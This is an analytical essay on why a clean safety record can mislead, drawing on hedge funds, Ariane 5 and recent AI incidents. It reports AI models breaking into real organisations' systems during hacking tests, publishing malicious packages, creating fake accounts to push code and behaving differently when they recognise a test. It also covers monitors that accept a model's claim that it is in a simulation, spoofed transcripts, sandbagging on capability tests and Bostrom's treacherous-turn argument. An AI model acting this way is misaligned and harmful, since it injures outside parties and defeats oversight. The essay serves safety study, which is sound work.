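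An organisation's rewards can reinforce the habit. In *Bold or reckless?*, a study of imagined workplaces, respondents on average gave a successful risk-taker a 79% chance of being promoted ahead of a more cautious colleague. If employers do promote people this way, those who skip checks without anything going wrong will end up deciding which checks everyone else must make.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

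Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default, though they could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

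Claude's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January at the 99.9th percentile. The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic sees this as a sign of growing trust, which is plausible, although people may also have found longer tasks to give Claude.

The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to their taste. The data also cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, in which case the rise would partly reflect who kept using Claude Code rather than a change in behaviour.

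Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. Most individual actions are harmless and even a careful user would approve them, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan they consider safe because they dislike its design.

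The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025. A particular worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Rehberger argued that companies relax human oversight because nothing went wrong last time, and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025) shared the concern in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm.

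They base their warning on experience in the industry and did not measure how many companies had relaxed their checks. But the warning is more serious for AI agents than the comparison with O-rings suggests, because attackers, unlike hot gas, choose their targets. They may ignore agents that can do little and become interested once companies give those agents access to money or customer data. A quiet period can therefore make attacks more likely if it encourages companies to grant such access.

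### Have users relaxed, or changed how they supervise?

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step because they now watch the work as a whole and intervene when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. But part of the increase probably comes from the change in settings, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop Claude by refusing one and have to interrupt instead.

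Overseeing an agent's work as a whole, instead of approving each action, also requires the user to pay attention. Many people turn on auto-approval so that they can do something else, and the flight simulator experiment suggests that they will then miss more problems. A user can interrupt and redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can't react in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

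On the other hand, approving each step may have caught so few problems that users lose almost no protection by giving it up. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the average rate, a user who stopped reviewing commands would let through only about 16% more dangerous ones, whereas a user who had been catching 90% would let through ten times as many.

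The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a month's work, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action. In the same test, that check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. For users who move to auto mode, fewer human approvals doesn't necessarily mean weaker precautions, but users who bypass all checks have nothing to replace manual approval.

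The retailer's supervisor may have been no better at spotting errors than the participants in the experiment. Suppose the supervisor read 6,000 refunds and found none wrong. If the supervisor would have noticed every error, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 2,000. If the supervisor noticed only 13.6% of errors, the bound rises to about 1 in 270, which is a much weaker reason to stop reading.

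To find out whether Claude's users have relaxed their checks, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session onwards and see whether each user's checks changed, and whether the change came after a run of success. With users' consent, they could also place harmless imitations of dangerous commands in real projects. If users with 750 sessions stopped as many of these commands as they had when they were new, by refusing or by interrupting in time, they would have changed how they check without becoming less careful. If they stopped far fewer, the extra interruptions would not have made up for the lost approval checks.

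It would also help to know why people interrupt Claude and where they let it act freely. Someone who corrects the style of a web page every few minutes is not necessarily watching for danger. A user who auto-approves work on a disposable copy but reviews every change to the live system is taking less risk than the overall figures suggest. Near misses would be especially informative. When Claude deletes an important file and the user happens to have a backup, researchers could check whether the user turns approvals back on after restoring the file.

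## Failures that nobody recorded

The upper bound on the refund agent's error rate depended on how many errors its supervisor would have noticed, and every clean record needs the same correction. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each occasion, and someone notices and records each failure with probability d. The chance of a recorded failure on each occasion is then pd, so the chance of none in n occasions is (1 − pd)^n. As in the rule of three, setting this to 0.05 gives pd ≈ 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/(nd).

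After 100,000 trials without a recorded failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 if people would notice every failure. If they would notice only one in ten, the bound is 3 in 10,000, the same as after 10,000 trials with perfect detection. If they would notice none, no number of trials gives any bound.

The formula uses a single d, but some failures are much easier to notice than others. The retailer's customers will report a missing refund, but perhaps not a wrongly refused warranty repair. The record limits only the number of refund errors, and there could be any number of wrongly refused repairs. A manager might set d at 0.5 and double the bound, guessing that each kind makes up half of all failures, but the record can't support that guess.

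### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

AI companies test their models' hacking skills before release, often with capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden information. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests.

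Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

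In the most serious case, Claude took login credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, it broke into a company's web application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the package had removed it automatically in less than an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone back to Anthropic. An outside defence can catch a failure that never enters the track record of the system that caused it.

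Before the review, the 141,006 runs would have looked like a clean record, with an upper bound of 2.1 break-ins per 100,000 runs. The three incidents involved six runs, or 4.3 per 100,000, twice the bound. Four of those runs attacked the same company, so it may be fairer to count three incidents, but even then the rate is right at the bound. The calculation failed mainly because it relied on someone noticing any break-in.

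The first search also missed some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The missing transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January, a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

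Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

With delays this long, the latest part of a record is usually the least complete. A quarter that looks clean in its final week may no longer look clean by the end of the year, so a company should give it less weight than a clean quarter from two years ago.

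### Why nobody had looked

Anthropic had been monitoring the coding agents its own staff use, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those in environments built by other companies. Staff watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally they only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six in which Claude broke into a real system.

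The company had relied largely on the test environment being sealed. Everything inside was fictional, so the tests appeared to carry little risk and closer checks seemed unnecessary. As a result, nobody learned that the environment was open. Confidence in a safeguard can discourage the checks that would show whether it works.

US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar (2026) also asked which models and periods the 141,006 runs covered, whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents, and whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. The network logs matter because they could reveal a connection to the internet even if the transcript was missing.

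OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for incidents. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on treating its tests as incident-free, and its record would have looked better as more time passed without a check.

In August, Anthropic re-examined its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of a properly configured test environment. It did find that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. These near misses had also gone unrecorded until the review.

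### Filters and logs switched off together

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a longer gap. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It also pays outside contractors to talk to the models and give feedback. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the contractors' platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

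According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so for eleven months d was zero for the usual way of finding them. An empty log looks the same whether nothing happened or logging was off. A company can tell the difference by regularly sending a known dangerous request through each platform and checking that the alarm goes off.

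Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations containing information that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

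The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378 red-teaming ones. Staff sampled only 30 of those, and although all 30 were clean, the group could still contain up to about 35 bad ones at the 95% confidence level. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would also have been hardest to recognise in this group, because asking dangerous questions was the job. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming role at one of its suppliers.

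Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has now changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", even though the review found no clear misuse. This correction is reasonable because the evidence behind the original rating was weaker than Anthropic had believed. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

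It also raised its current rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Part of the case for low risk was that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi asked, "are you sure you would notice?", and said that Anthropic had failed to notice real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

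Outside reviewers can't always fill such gaps. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find a flaw in its argument, but they have no way to find an incident the company missed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect future reviews to have different terms.

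### What public counts show

Public lists of AI incidents have grown quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in the year before. By September 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697. It is tempting to read such figures as a measure of how dangerous AI has become, but the number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often it fails, and what share of failures someone notices and reports. In this invented example, all three change:

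| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Failures per million sessions | 10 | 5 |
| Total failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 80 |

The public count quadruples while the number of failures doubles and the risk per session halves. Someone deciding whether to use the system should care most about the failure rate, while a regulator worried about total harm may care more about the 200 failures. Neither can calculate the figure they need from the 80 recorded incidents alone. The count could also fall in a year when AI became more dangerous, if companies stopped looking for failures or publishing them.

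Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. Incident 1,697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The harm came from misuse, and the reader may have worked as its maker intended. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and it listed 44 as of June 2026. In many of them, the agent cheated on METR's own tests, and a database of real-world harm might leave those cases out.

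METR found 18 of the 44 cases in its own evaluations, companies shared two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those 24, and OpenAI three. A company that publishes nothing would appear to have a spotless record, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models behave seven times as badly as OpenAI's. METR also found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and left out many of the less interesting cases.

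None of the agents in METR's list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported far worse incidents. At least two of Anthropic's break-ins had happened by June 2026, but METR could not have listed them because nobody knew about them.

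Whether an incident gets recorded also depends on who it happens to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. Epoch AI studies AI and published its own account, but a small business might have mistaken the same activity for spam. Even an expert who notices an agent may be unable to tell whose it is. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agents active on the public internet, includes a case from October in which both the model and its operator are unknown, so the behaviour can't count against any particular system's record.

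The number of recorded failures sometimes changes without any new incident. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise. By September, after closer study, the company had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. A count of alignment failures would have included none of the three incidents in July and all of them in September.

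A claim that a system is incident-free is therefore incomplete unless it states what counts as an incident and how hard people looked. In August, for example, METR (2026) reported that it had done "an initial scan" of its evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This wording makes it clear that a more thorough search might still find something.

More searching will probably raise the public counts. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was far more complex than the public knew. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that a trickle had become a flood within a few months. Some of the increase may reflect agents behaving worse, but companies were also going through records they had not read before.

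### How much a large search can prove

Anthropic could fairly reply that its search of 481 million transcripts is strong evidence because it found so little. Unlike an incident record built from complaints, a search doesn't depend on victims coming forward. If it finds each incident with probability d, the chance of missing all N further incidents is (1 − d)^N. A search that finds 90% of incidents and then finds nothing new makes two or more remaining incidents unlikely. At 50%, it makes five or more unlikely, and at 10%, 29 or more. Even a mediocre search can therefore rule out a large number of hidden incidents among the transcripts it covers.

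The strength of this evidence depends on d, which is hard to estimate. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would do that about 6% of the time. Four successes therefore rule out only values of d below about 47%. The four may also have been easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them and staff knew what they looked like.

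The size of the search can be misleading too. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from work in which a break-in was never likely, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would greatly understate the risk in hacking tests. A larger search leaves fewer places unchecked, but this one did not cover everything. For example, Anthropic's count of four excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

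The first stage set aside about 98% of the transcripts because they showed no clear sign of internet access. That filter suits a search for break-ins at other organisations, but it might miss an agent that damaged files on an isolated machine. The second stage can miss incidents too. thezvi notes that in the system Anthropic uses for routine monitoring, a second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

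The AI model that reads the transcripts can also reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic tested its routine monitor on the incident with the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions because it accepted the repeated statements in Claude's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. In another incident, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if Claude had not realised and written down that it had done harm. A transcript shows what a model did and wrote, but the damage may appear only on the victim's computer.

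Sometimes the transcript itself is false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. Logs that the agent cannot alter, such as network records kept on a separate machine, are a useful check on transcripts.

A company can measure d by planting realistic imitations of incidents and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all 60 of 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share it misses, at least for incidents that resemble the planted ones. The company should plant the imitations in the test environments, not add them to the transcripts just before the search. If Anthropic had done this before its July review, some of the imitations might have been in the batch that the review missed, and their absence from the results would have shown that the search was incomplete.

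## Good conduct that depends on being watched or on lacking the means

A company that would catch every incident may still learn little from a clean record. The retailer's agent had no access to card numbers, so its empty log is no evidence of how it would handle them. Other systems behave well because someone is checking, and their records stay clean while the checks last. Finance has clear examples of this problem, because a fund manager can deliberately produce a good record.

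### Selling insurance against a crash

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) uses actual market prices to calculate the results of an imaginary hedge fund from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund gained an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. It made a profit every year and ended with 27 times its starting money. Its Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, was twice that of the index.

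Lo named the fund Capital Decimation Partners. It only sold put options on the S&P 500, which would pay the buyer if the index fell more than about 7% by a set date, at most three months away. The buyers were in effect paying for insurance against a crash, and in most months the fund kept their premiums and paid out nothing. The strategy required no skill at choosing investments.

The record does contain a warning, since the fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998. But it gained 27% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor could easily have concluded that it had proved it could survive a crisis. Lo lists the fund's positions, so we can calculate the effect of a worse crisis. At the start, the fund had $10 million and collected about $1 million in premiums. If the index had then fallen by 20.5% in a day, as it did on October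 19, 1987, the fund would have owed about $12 million.

Lo points out that reinsurance companies also sell protection against rare disasters, but they know what they are selling and hold reserves to match. Investors in a secretive fund may not know that it sells such protection, and even a full list of its holdings might not help them. Lo describes a second fund that buys more of a share as its price falls and sells as it rises, in amounts that reproduce the results of selling a put option. To a casual reader, the fund's trades look like ordinary bargain hunting. Similarly, *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) describes a large set of simulated funds that sell options and look identical on the form that US hedge funds file with regulators.

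### A record that an unskilled manager can copy

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2010 that no system of fees based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones who imitate them. An example shows why. A manager holds $100 million of investors' money in safe government bills (ignoring interest). The manager sells contracts that each pay $1 if an event, such as a severe fall in share prices, happens during the year. The event has a 5% chance, so a fair price is 5 cents. By selling about 105.3 million contracts, the manager collects $5.3 million, and the fund has just enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.

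The fund gains 5.3% in 95% of years and loses all of its investors' money in the other 5%. The investors' average return is therefore zero before fees and negative after them.

A skilled manager who really beats government bills by 5.3% every year has the same record as the imitator until the event happens. The imitator has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without the event, so ten perfect years multiply the odds of skill by about 1.7. An investor who initially thought a manager had a 10% chance of being skilled should raise that to about 16%. An imitator who keeps a fifth of the profits earns more than $1 million a year.

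As in the peso problem, the rare loss is missing from the sample, but here the manager has chosen the risk because the loss will probably stay missing. Foster and Young found that delaying bonuses or taking them back after a loss would not solve the problem unless investors could also see the manager's positions and strategy. Lo's second fund suggests that seeing the positions may not be enough.

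Bernard Madoff invented his returns, so he did not need to take hidden risks. For about 18 years, his clients received statements showing steady gains of a little under 1% a month and hardly any losing months. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than there was. Such steady gains were suspicious, because the strategy Madoff claimed to follow should have lost money more often. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos had been telling regulators this for years.

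### The treacherous turn

Fund managers want to look good because investors reward them for it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an advanced AI system could have a similar reason to look safe, and told a story about a society that is deceived.

Over several decades, the society puts AI into its cars, factories and weapons. Early on, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers make them smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from plenty of data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a system with general intelligence and test it in isolation. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Critics have wrongly predicted disaster many times, and whole industries now depend on the technology.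 The researchers release the system, and it turns on them.

The trend in the story is real, but it comes from machines that did harm by mistake. Greater intelligence reduces mistakes, but it would also make a system with a harmful goal better at achieving it. Safer trucks provide no evidence about that risk, however many there are.

Bostrom calls the sudden change of conduct a treacherous turn. The argument that it could happen has six steps.

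1. The system has a goal that its makers would not endorse, perhaps because training produced something slightly different from what they intended.
2. It could achieve more of this goal with more freedom and resources, and very little of it if people shut it down or retrained it.
3. It understands that people are judging its conduct, and that they would intervene if it revealed the goal.
4. It is still too weak to resist them, so behaving well is the best way to pursue the goal.
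5. Its power grows, either because people come to trust it or because its abilities improve.
6. Eventually its chance of success is high enough that acting serves the goal better than waiting.

Bostrom notes that good behaviour in confinement is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. It is therefore as uninformative as the turkey's meals.

The first step is the most disputed, because it is unclear how often training produces a stable goal of this kind. The last step is also demanding, because the system must decide when to act as well as whether to. Suppose it values success at 100, continued obedience at 20 and getting caught at 0. Acting is better than obeying for ever once the chance of success exceeds 20%, but if another year of obedience would raise that chance from 30% to 60%, the system should wait. Waiting is also risky, because AI companies often replace their models within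 months, and the next model may not share the goal. A model that expects to be replaced therefore has a reason to act early, even if its chance of success is low, and a failed attempt would warn everyone.

Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no hiding or waiting. A system built to make its sponsor happy may at first find that being helpful works best. Once it is clever enough, it may find that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. It behaved well early on only because it lacked the means to do something worse.

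### Three agents with the same record

Suppose the retailer's managers are thinking of giving their agent access to the customer database. The agent could be one of three kinds. An unable agent would misuse the data but has never had the chance. A well-disposed agent would not misuse it. A waiting agent would misuse the data only if it expected to get away with it.

| | No access | Access under close supervision | Access when nobody is likely to notice |
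|---|---|---|---|
| Unable agent | Clean | Harm | Harm |
| Well-disposed agent | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Waiting agent | Clean | Clean | Harm |

The agent had no access during its first year, and without access an agent has the same record whether it is well-disposed, unable or waiting. If the managers began the year 79% sure that the agent was well-disposed, with a 20% chance that it was unable and a 1% chance that it was waiting, they should end the year with the same figures.

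A clean trial with access and close supervision would rule out the unable agent. The probability that the agent is well-disposed would rise to almost 99%, and the probability that it is waiting would also rise slightly, from 1% to about 1.3%. Longer or additional supervised trials would not change these probabilities. To learn more, the managers would need evidence from the agent's internals or training, or a check that the agent did not recognise as one.

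### Tests that a system recognises

A system can behave differently under test without planning anything. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The cars' clean test records were as misleading as they would have been if the cars had goals of their own.

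AI models increasingly recognise tests as well. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software developer outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

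In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how common such behaviour is by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, with two to five runs of each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
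|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
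| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have equally clean records, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it thought an attack would be too difficult, so it looks more like the unable agent. OpenAI's later, more capable models did attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that greater capability may be part of the reason. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought no real people were involved.

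Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned, as one would hope, that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 had considered in only 2% of its runs. The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

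Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 statements that the developer was real or had no connection with the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about the attack, the model usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. A model's record of good answers may therefore be poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a difficult task.

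Training may be partly responsible. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning leans towards conclusions that let them finish a task, regardless of the evidence, but they did not know enough about the training to be confident. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a good record does not show whether the model is trying to satisfy the grader or the developers. The difference could matter when a model is deployed and believes that nobody is grading it.

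These results support the step in Bostrom's argument that requires a system to know when people are judging it. They don't amount to a treacherous turn, because Mythos 5 wrote down what it was doing and did not wait for a better opportunity.

### Would hidden misconduct have left traces?

Anthropic's main reply is that its models would be bad at hiding a harmful goal while waiting for a chance to act on it. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the company's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly undermine the checks people use to judge and limit a model's behaviour. They could not have reliably hidden a coherent harmful goal across an enormous amount of use, including high-stakes work. If any of them had been pursuing one, it would have slipped, and people would have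 seen warning signs. Nobody saw any, so these models probably had no such goal, and Anthropic's training methods probably tend not to produce one.

If the reply is right, a waiting agent's record would not stay clean for long, so a clean record is evidence against a hidden goal. Suppose a model with a hidden goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away on each of 10,000 occasions. The chance that it never slips is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record multiplies the odds against a hidden goal by about 22,000. If a more able model has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of slipping on each occasion, it has a 90% chance of never slipping, and the same clean record multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

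The reply therefore weakens as models become more capable, even if their records stay equally clean, because it depends on separate evidence that they are still bad at hiding things. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in a pilot report on Anthropic's earlier models, finding a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misconduct would contribute to a catastrophe.

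Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 again relies on the claim that the models' covert capabilities are weak. The evidence is that the models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true, and objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. Anthropic admits in the report that it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were.

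The abilities of the newest models are also getting harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage from the August report about an unreleased model, in which Anthropic says it is less confident in one of its assessments than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in ability.

Experiments give some support to both sides. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, though researchers caught them in these cases. UK AISI tested whether three earlier Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no sabotage. It warned, however, that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this.

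The reply also depends on people noticing a slip when it happens. When Anthropic published its argument in April, it did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January. The incident weakens the assumption that "we would have seen signs", though it does not show that the model had a hidden goal.

### A patient strategy that leaves no trace

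Anthropic acknowledges the most difficult case for its argument, in which a model decides that it cannot risk getting caught and then either does nothing harmful or acts only in ways that nobody notices for many months. Its clean record would not be sufficient evidence of good intentions. Anthropic still finds it "very unlikely" that any model up to Opus 4.6 followed such a strategy.

Its main reason is that the strategy would have had to work without any earlier failures. Models do not usually go straight from being unable to deceive anyone to deceiving everyone, so a series of models with hidden goals should include some that tried to deceive people and did it badly. Complete success is even harder because a popular model runs in a vast number of separate sessions, and a single copy that misjudged its chances could expose the rest.

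Anthropic has also deliberately trained models to be misaligned. It succeeded, but found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Its limited work examining the insides of recent models gave it some further reassurance.

This argument is good for the models it covers but weaker for their successors, about which Anthropic does not make the same claim. Ability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so the company gave less weight to the continuity argument, which infers a new model's good conduct from that of earlier models. A large enough increase could let a model skip the clumsy stage. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

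People would also have to recognise a clumsy attempt as an attempt. In Bostrom's story, investigators blamed every early accident on poor judgement. They were right, but an attempt at something worse might have looked much the same. Today, researchers mostly attribute misconduct by AI agents to excessive eagerness to finish a task. The evidence supports this, but such eagerness could explain almost anything an agent might do while it has a task. A company that is reassured by seeing no failed attempts should therefore write down in advance what one would look like, and have someone outside the company compare each new incident with that description.

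## Whether one system's record counts for its successor

In its continuity argument, Anthropic treats the record of earlier models as evidence about a new one. Manufacturers have long reasoned the same way about software, because a program that has worked for years seems safer than a new one. In two well-known accidents, the reused software had a good record, but the machine around it had changed.

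### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, came from Ariane 4, along with most of that system's software. The software had worked on dozens of Ariane 4 flights but failed on the new rocket. The official inquiry board reconstructed how the failure happened.

1. **A leftover function.** One part of the program aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown they had stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.
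2. **An unprotected number.** The function calculated a value related to horizontal speed and stored it in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. Engineers had protected four similar conversions against larger numbers. They left this one and two others unprotected to save computing time, because Ariane 4 could not produce a number that large.
3. **A faster rocket.** Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly. About 37 seconds after ignition the number no longer fitted, and the unit shut itself down.
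4. **An identical backup.** The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
5. **A misread message.** The failed unit sent out an error report, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered sideways, began to break up and destroyed itself, along with four scientific satellites.

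More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none could reach the speed that triggered it. Testing the real unit in a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have revealed it. But the project's full-system tests used a simulation of the unit, because engineers considered the real one already qualified.

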